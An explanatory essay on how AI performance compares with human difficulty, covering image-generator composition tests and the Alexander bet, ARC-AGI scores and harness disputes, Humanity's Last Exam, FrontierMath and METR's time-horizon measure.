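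The formula for accumulated error in Utsho and colleagues' paper predicts an abrupt drop in accuracy for any system that makes occasional slips, including a person who reasons perfectly well. Yet they take the abrupt drop as a sign of fragile shortcuts, because they assume that a system that really reasons would get worse gradually. They define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply. Every declining curve has such a point, so finding one does not distinguish shortcuts from slips.

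If models fail the puzzle because of occasional slips, catching those slips should restore their scores. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved a twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It splits the task into single moves and has several runs of a language model vote on each. Without such checks, a model that erred once in a million moves would finish just 35% of the time.

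Voting works because independent errors rarely coincide. If a model errs once in 1,000 moves, a majority of five independent runs will be wrong on at most about one move in 100 million, which is enough to solve the twenty-disc puzzle 99% of the time. MAKER's success is good evidence that language models can carry out the procedure at almost any length when something catches their errors. It is weaker evidence that they can reason through a long task alone, because the designers decided how to divide the work and when to check it.

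## Making a picture from a written description

In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, both sides compared models with people nobody had tested. Comparisons between people and image generators have the same problem, and it is harder to fix because making a picture from a description involves several tasks, some easy for people and others very hard.

An illustrator drawing a raven with a key in its mouth must understand the description, plan where everything goes, render the lines, colours and surfaces, and check the result against the description. An image generator may not follow these steps one by one, but its picture has to meet the same demands.

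### Which parts people find easy

Most adults immediately understand a sentence that uses a relation such as "in", "on" or "helping". Conwell and Ullman (2022) built their test in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* from such relations, partly because earlier research suggested that children grasp them early and that people perceive them quickly.

A rough plan is easy too. Someone who can't draw can still put a box labelled "raven" on a stick figure's shoulder and a smaller box labelled "key" at the raven's beak. Getting the sizes, perspective and overlaps right across a whole library scene is much harder, and so is rendering, which takes painters years to learn.

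Drawing a familiar machine from memory is also hard because many people probably do not know how its parts fit together. In *The Science of Cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to draw a bicycle and to pick the correct version from several drawings. They made frequent and serious mistakes, such as running the chain around both wheels. Cyclists and people who could look at a real bicycle during the test made fewer mistakes, but still made some. Poor drawing skill cannot explain why people picked wrong drawings. An image generator that runs the chain around both wheels makes a mistake that many people would also make.

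Checking a picture against its description is easy when the description is short and states everything that matters, but it gets harder as the description grows. In *ConceptMix*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked ten people whether pictures matched their prompts, first as a whole and then one detail at a time. In about 9% of cases, a rater's overall verdict contradicted their own answers about the details. On prompts with seven requirements besides the main object, people also gave much higher scores than GPT-4o, the automatic grader. The researchers suspect that people overlooked mistakes.

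In 2023, people still seemed clearly better than AI models at judging text and images. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reported that models could generate them better than people could but were worse at judging them, although the results varied with the task. A person who can paint a good raven can normally recognise one. If a machine can make pictures without being able to judge them, a convincing picture is weak evidence that the machine understands the scene.

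Since then, researchers have used AI for much of the judging. GPT-4o matched the majority answer of Wu and colleagues' raters on 91% of questions about objects, but only 73% of those about spatial relations. Later benchmarks rely on similar models for their main scores. The gap has therefore narrowed for yes-or-no questions about a single visible detail, but the models' low scores on the July 2026 exam of visual tasks show that it remains for vision in general.

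### Simple relations in 2022

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in 2022, learned to reconstruct images that had random noise added to them, so that it could later turn pure noise into a new picture. A second network, CLIP, steered the picture towards the prompt. CLIP converts a text and an image into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the text and image belong together. Conwell and Ullman point out that very little in this design explicitly records word order, so the difference between "a spoon in a cup" and "a cup on a spoon" could easily get lost.

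The researchers combined 15 relations with 12 objects and characters, including a teacup, a robot and an iguana, to make 75 short prompts, and collected 18 pictures for each. Then 169 people looked at grids of pictures and selected every picture that matched the prompt above the grid. On average, raters accepted a picture only 22.2% of the time. The figure was 28.4% for relations that involve an agent, such as kicking, and 16.9% for purely physical ones, such as "under". No relation reached an average acceptance of 50%.

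Results varied widely between prompts. Raters accepted 87% of the pictures generated for a prompt about a child touching a bowl, but only 11% for one about a monkey touching an iguana. Conwell and Ullman suspect that DALL-E 2 succeeded mainly where its training images already contained the arrangement, and that it had not learned what "touching" means.

They conclude that DALL-E 2 lacked something that "even infants seem already to know". But this compares a machine's drawings with the perception of infants, who cannot draw a teacup under a cylinder either. The comparison is fair only if DALL-E 2 failed at the relation itself and not at a later step, such as rendering. The two spoon prompts are good evidence that it did, because a cup on a spoon takes no more skill to render than a spoon in a cup, yet DALL-E 2 easily produced only the spoon in a cup.

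### A bet about ravens and llamas

In 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted designs for stained-glass windows. The artists he asked had balked, so he tried DALL-E 2. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven holding a key, it put a stained-glass window in the library instead of making the picture look like stained glass, and none of the pictures included the key. Alexander guessed that a few months of research would solve such problems. One of his readers, Vitor, replied that truly solving them required an internal model of the world and seemed AI-complete.

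In June 2022, the two men bet $100 on whether the best image generator of June 2025 could draw these five scenes:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. In oils, a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat.
3. In digital art, a child crosses a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. In a 3D render, an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick.
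5. In pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball.

The generator would get ten attempts at each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail.

Alexander claimed victory three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 0/5 each, Google's PARTI 2/5 and Google's Imagen 3/5. Google did not let Imagen depict people, so the prompts used robots instead. He accepted Imagen's cat, llama and basketball pictures, and treated a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a robot farmer.

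These scores were Alexander's own. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts that Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had professional raters judge the same pictures. They gave Imagen 1/5, passing only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot did not look much like a farmer, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

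People reached both verdicts by looking at the same few pictures, so even checking a picture can be difficult when nobody has said how red a red basketball must be. The robots made checking harder because, although farmers have a familiar appearance, there is no agreed way for a robot to look like a farmer.

### What ten attempts can hide

The raven prompt contains roughly five requirements: the picture looks like stained glass, it shows a woman in a library, there is a raven, the raven is on her shoulder, and the key is in its mouth. Suppose a generator meets each requirement 80% of the time, and that requirements and attempts are all independent. Then

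P(one picture is fully correct) = 0.8^5 ≈ 33%

P(at least one of ten is fully correct) = 1 − (1 − 0.33)^10 ≈ 98%

The same generator looks unreliable to a user who asks for one picture but almost perfect under the rules of the bet. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates and for the whole bet, assuming all five prompts are equally hard.

| Each requirement met | One picture correct | At least one of ten correct | Bet won (three of five prompts) |
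|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 27% | 13% |
| 60% | 8% | 55% | 60% |
| 70% | 17% | 84% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 59% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Under these assumptions, a generator that gets only 8% of its pictures right would probably win the bet.

Real attempts are not independent, though, because a generator that gets a prompt wrong once will tend to get it wrong again. In the extreme case, it could draw a third of all prompts correctly every time and never draw the others correctly. Overall, 33% of its pictures would still be correct, but ten attempts at a prompt would be no better than one. DALL-E 2's pictures of the woman in the library were close to this extreme, since none of them included the key.

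Allowing ten attempts also means that a person, rather than the machine, checks which picture is correct. This is reasonable for a tool whose users can see at a glance which picture they want, but it makes comparison with people misleading unless they get ten attempts too. An illustrator who met each requirement 95% of the time would get the whole picture right on the first attempt 77% of the time. That is lower than the generator's 98% from ten attempts, although the illustrator is far more reliable on each attempt.

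### Counting, negation and longer prompts in 2024

By January 2024, OpenAI had replaced DALL-E 2 with DALL-E 3. Chen, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that the new model had still not won the bet. It succeeded on two of the five prompts, the cat and the farmer. The cat was correct in nine pictures out of ten, while no picture had the key in the raven's mouth or the bell on the llama's tail. The fox wore lipstick in one picture, but the astronaut wasn't exactly holding the fox. If errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, the results would rarely split so sharply between prompts that nearly always succeeded and prompts that always failed.

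Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024), in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, examined DALL-E 3 more systematically, again with human raters. ChatGPT normally rewrites a prompt before DALL-E 3 receives it, so they told ChatGPT not to change the wording. On physical relations, raters accepted pictures 45% of the time, compared with 16.9% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts. Acceptance was about 75% when the prompt asked for one object, dropped noticeably at four and was about 9% at six.

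Negation was harder still. When the prompt asked for something that was not a sheep, DALL-E 3 drew a sheep. Raters accepted only 12.3% of the pictures for these prompts, or 40.7% when ChatGPT could rewrite the prompts first. Most of the rewrites still mentioned the unwanted object alongside suggestions for other objects, and it often stayed in the picture. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a broader comparison of image and video generators, also found negation the most difficult skill.

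Conwell and colleagues note that people have related difficulties. Someone told not to think of a white bear tends to think of one, and people can tell up to three or four objects apart at a glance but have to count larger groups. But these difficulties affect thinking and seeing rather than drawing. Almost anyone told not to draw a sheep can draw a shoebox instead, even while thinking of the sheep, and can draw six fish by counting to six.

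The same researchers also tested a system with a separate planning step. GPT-4 first wrote a layout that assigned each object a rectangle, and a version of Stable Diffusion then filled in the picture. Raters accepted only 29.4% of its pictures of the same relations. For a blanket covering a potato, the layout placed a small potato rectangle inside a larger blanket rectangle. It could not show which object was in front, so the potato ended up on the blanket. A person who sketched a plan would probably leave the potato out or draw a bump. A separate planning step therefore helps a machine only if the plan can express what the picture must show.

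ConceptMix tests how well image generators follow prompts as the number of requirements grows. It picks an object and k further concepts at random, such as a colour, a number, a texture or a position, and GPT-4o turns them into a natural prompt. A picture scores 1 if it satisfies all k + 1 requirements and 0 otherwise. Of the eight generators tested, DALL-E 3 did best but struggled at k = 5, and the scores of several freely available models dropped sharply as k rose.

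Some of that drop is built into the scoring, as with the growing towers in the Tower of Hanoi. A generator that meets each requirement 80% of the time, however many there are, scores 64% at k = 1 and 26% at k = 5. To show that combining requirements is itself difficult, a tester has to find that scores fall faster than this. Wu and colleagues offer one reason they might, having found that LAION, a popular collection of training images, severely lacks descriptions combining more than three concepts.

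### Unusual scenes and a comparison with people

If image generators rely on familiar arrangements, they should do worse when a prompt swaps the usual roles. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with DALL-E 3 in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*. On Conwell and Ullman's simple prompts, DALL-E 3 clearly outperformed DALL-E 2, and average acceptance exceeded 80% for some relations, such as "on" and "near". Results were significantly worse when the researchers reversed the roles, for example by asking for a rabbit chasing a tiger. Acceptance barely fell for "near" and "touching", as expected, because they mean the same in both directions. Acceptance was also low for most combinations of two relations among three objects, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

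It is less clear how much familiarity explains. Fu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between how plausible a language model rated a prompt and how well the pictures matched it. Conwell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between how well the pictures matched a prompt and how often its phrases occur in books. Fu and colleagues used 600 individual pictures, while Conwell and colleagues used averages for 35 prompts, so averaging probably accounts for part of the difference, as it did with the correlations between human and AI difficulty.

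Fu and colleagues conclude that the systems they tested perform "well below the level of human participants". They apply this conclusion to both generating and interpreting images, but they tested people only on interpretation. In one experiment, people and five language models that accept images had to infer a rule from a few examples, such as whether two shapes were the same. People beat all five models, and four of the models did no better than chance when the rule involved six objects. People also got worse as the number of objects rose, but more slowly than those four models. This is evidence that the models were worse than people at interpreting relations, but it doesn't show whether people would draw a spoon tied to a box better than DALL-E 3 did.

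### How the bet ended

Google's Imagen 3 came close to settling the bet around the end of 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave it 4/5, marking only the raven as wrong. Alexander, judging a December claim about the same generator, gave it 3/5 because the fox also lacked lipstick. Neither score was official.

On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly, each at the first attempt. The writer Gwern, the judge both sides had agreed on, declared Alexander the winner, but noted that the ball counted as red only if one allowed for the picture's yellow tint. Getting every scene right at the first attempt is much stronger evidence of reliability than the bet required, because a generator that is right a third of the time would do so only about one time in 250.

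Alexander then gave GPT-4o a longer prompt, in which a fox wears lipstick, holds a red basketball under its arm and reads a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven on its shoulder has a key in its mouth. It still got some details wrong. He conceded that a smart person can handle a prompt of any complexity. He explains the errors by comparing the generator to someone who hears a long request once and has to remember it all, and he expects the problem to disappear when AI systems can draw part of a picture, reread the prompt and continue. In effect, he attributes the errors to a lack of planning and checking. He admits he can't prove this, and the prompt remains available to the generator throughout.

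Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agrees that Alexander won but denies that the win shows AI has mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so the prompts or similar pictures could have entered the training data. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

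Marcus's warning about public prompts is sound, but his example doesn't isolate their effect, because the new prompt is also much longer than the old ones. It has about ten requirements, and a generator that met each one 90% of the time would still have an 18% chance of failing four times in a row. A fair test of memorisation would use new prompts as short as those in the bet. Marcus gives one himself, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and reports that GPT-4o drew it correctly. This single success is weak evidence against the idea that GPT-4o had only memorised the prompts.

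His result supports the more modest conclusion that, in mid-2025, combining a few familiar things was no longer hard for AI, but combining many unusual things still was. Some unusual things, like the five-legged dog, also require the generator to depart from a shape that is common in its training data.

### Crowded scenes and the generators of 2026

As simple prompts became easy, researchers wrote harder ones. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) introduced T2I-CoReBench, a benchmark of 1,080 prompts. About a third of them test composition and list around 20 visible elements each. The others require the generator to infer something, such as the juice that bursts out when a fist squeezes a ripe tomato. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the pictures by answering about 13,500 yes-or-no questions.

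Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest of 38 image generators, with 89.7% on composition prompts and 82.7% on prompts that require inference. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an older and much smaller model, scored 40.4% and 34.5%. Among the composition prompts, Nano Banana Pro scored lowest on those that specify many relations, at 83.4%.

These figures are shares of correct elements, so they are much higher than all-or-nothing scores would be. A prompt of the last type specifies about 15 relations. If errors were independent, a generator that got each relation right 83.4% of the time would produce a fully correct picture about 7% of the time. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the hardest prompts. None of these percentages shows how close generators are to people, because the main results include no human drawings.

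The same paper separates working out what to draw (inference) from drawing it (rendering). OpenAI's o3, a language model, rewrote the prompts to state what the generator would otherwise have had to infer. This raised the inference score of Qwen-Image, a freely available generator, from 49.3% to 72.7%. Many of its failures therefore came from not working out what to draw. Google's original Nano Banana gained only 4.6 percentage points, from 73.6% to 78.2%, presumably because it already did most of this reasoning.

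Some failures remained after the rewriting. One prompt implied a car with square wheels, and generators drew round ones even when the new wording explicitly asked for square ones. The researchers suggest that the link between cars and round wheels is too strong for the text to override. A child who can draw a car can give it square wheels, so this task was hard only for AI, and probably not because the generators failed to understand the prompt.

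Scores on some older benchmarks are now so high that small differences mean little. *LLaDA-Image* (September 2026) says this about GenEval and DPG-Bench, and adds that their rankings can differ considerably from people's preferences. In one of its own comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 leads with 64.7 points, about five more than the best Google generator. *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), a benchmark designed to test the limits of the best generators, instead ranks Nano Banana Pro first, with 23.9 under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking. The newer GPT-Image-2.5 is on a par with Nano Banana 2, which scores 12.4 and 25.4. Better prompts helped GPT-Image-2.5 considerably with writing text in pictures but hardly at all with spatial and three-dimensional reasoning.

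These low scores are consistent with the result of the bet, since the prompts are much harder. They also don't show that people would do better, because a prompt can be too hard for both the best generators and nearly all illustrators.

Image generators still have trouble with counting. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, tested four commercial generators on the 48 hardest of about 7,000 descriptions of photographs. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, and both lost points mainly for wrong numbers of objects and for misshapen or fused parts. According to the researchers, generators miscount because nothing in them explicitly represents "exactly four", so the number has to emerge from a learned link between text and pixels.

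AI models did all the grading in this study, and in one of its worked examples the grading was inconsistent. The prompt described a car-shaped mailbox with the address "1118 PRINTERY RD." on a sign. FLUX.2 met seven of eight requirements, worth 44 of 54 points, but its mailbox did not look like a car. It then lost another 17 points for errors that the grader found in the picture, leaving it with 27 points, or 50%. Six of those 17 points were for garbled or incomplete letters on the sign, although the same grader had just accepted that the sign displayed the address exactly. Without that deduction, the score would have been 61%. A person might also have misread the sign, but probably would not have given both answers after reading it once.

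### Describing, arranging and painting

The tasks that were most clearly hard only for AI were putting the right things in the picture and arranging them correctly. People can easily tell who should be holding the basketball, count out six fish, and leave out a sheep. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 often got these things wrong, even though they produced surfaces and lighting that most people could not paint. Whether a task is hard only for AI depends on the date, however. The best generators of 2026 usually get simple relations right but still miscount in crowded scenes. The negation results are from 2024, before any of these 2026 generators were released.

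Image models also fail at tasks that are hard for people. Most adults cannot paint a convincing hand, keep shadows consistent across a room, or imitate stained glass, and many don't know where a bicycle chain goes. Few could include all 25 objects from a description they heard once, but most could with the list in front of them. Alexander's comparison with memory therefore depends on whether the person can reread the prompt.

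This division rests more on common experience than on measurement. Conwell and Ullman, Fu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues asked people to judge generated pictures, not to draw the scenes themselves. A human baseline for image generation would therefore need new data, and the result would depend heavily on what the participants were asked to do.

A tester could give people the raven prompt and ask them to describe the picture, arrange it or paint it. To describe it, they say where the key belongs or choose the matching picture from several. To arrange it, they put cut-out pictures of a woman, a raven, a key and a library in the right places. To paint it, they produce the finished stained-glass picture themselves. Suppose that 99 of 100 adults succeed at describing, 97 at arranging and 4 at painting. The same prompt would then be easy for people on the first two baselines and very hard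 on the third.

Testers would also have to give people and generators the same number of attempts and have the same judges mark the pictures without telling them who made each one. They would need to say whether the participants could look at photographs of ravens and how long they had, since an hour might be enough for the cut-outs but far too short for the painting.

Each baseline suits a different kind of error. If the key is on the ground beside the raven, the picture should be compared with those of people who arrange cut-outs, nearly all of whom would put the key in the beak. Fused fingers on the woman's hand should instead be compared with the work of people who paint, most of whom would have drawn a worse hand.

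## How tests of AI progress use human difficulty

Image generators still lack human baselines, but the designers of several other tests have had to decide which people to compare AI with, and their choice changes what a rising score means. Some collect tasks that ordinary people can do but AI systems can't, while others collect questions that nearly everyone would fail. The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people at their work and uses those times as a scale for AI.

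### Puzzles that untrained people can solve

The best-known tests of the first kind are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs them. Its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

A task in ARC-AGI-1, the first version, from 2019, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed outline with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, is harder and often requires several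 steps of reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Without instructions, the player has to work out the goal and what the keys do by experimenting, over at least six levels that build on each other. To rule out success by luck, the developers ran programs that played at random for up to a million steps, and required that these programs beat no level after the first.

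The foundation also tests its tasks on people. It invited more than 400 untrained people to try the tasks in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and kept a task only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes sessions with 458 members of the public, who had a single attempt at each game. Every game the developers kept was finished by at least two people.

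This is the basis for the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. The claim is true of the group, but it is easy to misread as saying that each person can solve every game. The foundation has published 342 human attempts at the 25 public games, and the player finished the game in only 145 of them (42%). In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it. Only two of the 14 who played the hardest did, though most of the others completed at least six of its nine levels.

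Fairly hard games can pass the selection rule. If four in five people fail a game, there is still a 62% chance that at least two of ten players will finish it. The 100% figure is therefore closer to Yampolskiy's HumanBest than to his HumanAverage. A typical game is moderately hard for an ordinary person, as measured by failure on a first attempt.

### The rise in ARC-AGI scores

A score on ARC-AGI-2 is the share of tasks solved. ARC-AGI-3 also takes efficiency into account. If the AI completes a level, its score for that level is

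(h / a)^2

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the median number among the people who completed the level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out how steep this penalty is. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level can earn at most 115%, so a fast level can partly make up for a slow one. Thinking between actions costs nothing.

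A score below 1% could therefore come from a system that finishes every level very slowly, but the early models mostly failed to finish. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in May 2026.

The table shows scores on both versions. It combines ARC Prize's leaderboard with two earlier results. The first is the 3% score reported in a 2025 forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The second is the best score that ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model by December 2025.

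| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3 | 3% | Not yet released |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Not yet released |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had also scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. But an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so some tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" can be much harder than others for the same model.

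### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best run scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program that passes each frame of the game to the model and sends back its move. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these keep the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

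OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, and scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

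OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. So most of the gap between the two harnesses seems to come from memory, which is an auxiliary factor when testing whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game.

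The Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with the people in the San Francisco sessions, because they remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under that harness's conditions. That is reasonable if the test is partly meant to measure how well a model keeps notes, though nobody has tested people who forget their reasoning after every move.

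TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

People and models also receive the games in different forms. A person sees a coloured picture, while a model gets a text listing of 4,096 cells. The designers meant to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception largely determines the results. If so, the low scores of early 2026 partly reflected the difficulty models had in recognising shapes from text. The later scores show that models could overcome this difficulty.

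### What a rise on such puzzles shows

These tests never required rare knowledge or exceptional skill, so a higher score is evidence that a weakness particular to AI has shrunk. Before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing far more actions than people, even on games it could solve. Using the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

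Astra matched humans in the number of actions it took, but it cost more per game. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize used a non-public set that can contain at most 110 of the 135 games, so the run cost at least $170 per game. Human participants cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from practice on similar tasks. The foundation suspects that such practice raised scores on the first two versions. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation thinks models may have trained on so many generated puzzles, by accident or on purpose, that little in the test was new to them.

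A similar dispute followed the jump to 30% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private test of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making its first move. However, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with the model having been trained on that genre of game. Kamradt replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

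Practice and better reasoning may both have contributed. Testing on new games in an unfamiliar genre would be a good way to separate their effects. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly recommends that future tests use private tasks that differ in kind from the public ones.

### Questions that nearly everyone would fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had the opposite aim. Models were already scoring over 90% on popular exams, so the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI asked specialists around the world for questions at the limit of human knowledge. An early version had 2,700 questions in dozens of subjects. The best models got fewer than 10% right at launch, partly because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer.

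*Nature* published the exam in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported that Google's Gemini 3 scored 48.4%. That is far above the launch scores, but Gemini 3 still got about half the questions wrong.

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch measured 97.6% and declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

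The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems instead of the original 50, after an update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, so corrections can raise scores. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect system would have scored 58%. Most of the rise from 5% must therefore have come from better systems.

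A high score on questions like these shows that an AI system can do something very few people can, but it is poor evidence that the system has the other abilities that people who pass such exams usually have. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that the understanding people need to pass the bar exam carries over to legal practice. In an AI system, it argues, the exam measures "only performance on the test itself", so a pass doesn't show that the system can counsel a nervous client.

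The word "only" is too strong, because a model that answers new legal questions correctly will probably answer other questions of the same kind correctly too. But predicting job performance from exam results relies on abilities that tend to occur together in people and may not in AI, so evaluators would have to test those abilities separately.

### When both kinds of score rise

By the autumn of 2026, AI scores were near the maximum both on puzzles that untrained people can solve and on mathematics that almost nobody can do. This is strong evidence against the idea that recent progress was confined to tasks that experts find hard. Results within six months showed that the ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 were not a sign of a lasting limit.

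Scores on the two benchmarks cannot show whether a single improvement in general reasoning caused both rises or the companies worked on each kind of task separately. Astra's near-maximum scores on both might suggest a single improvement, but both benchmarks are famous and attract a great deal of effort, so separate work could also explain the scores.

Designers of both kinds of test choose tasks that current systems fail, so the scores start near zero and can only go up. This may make progress on the two kinds look more similar than it is. AI may be improving more slowly on tasks outside well-known benchmarks. The models that did badly on the July 2026 exam of visual tasks were older than Astra, but their results are still a reason not to treat ARC-AGI as representative of everything people find easy.

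### Human working time as a scale

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, rather than sorting tasks into easy and hard. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes. They found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up from 2024.

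To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

This curve has the same form as the one-parameter model from educational testing, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But METR sets the difficulty in advance from human times instead of estimating it from the test-takers' answers. Under this curve, two tasks that take people equally long count as equally hard for AI.

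Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, provides an example of how the curve works. On METR's older set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β times the natural logarithm of 289/27 must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which makes β 0.585. For a task that takes people an hour, β times the natural logarithm of 289/60 is 0.92, which gives a chance of success of about 71%.

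The two horizons differ by more than a factor of ten. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes such gaps and considers a simpler rule, in which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This resembles the steady rate of slips in the Tower of Hanoi. The table compares the rule with METR's curve for Opus 4.5, using the same 50% horizon for both.

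| Time people need | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

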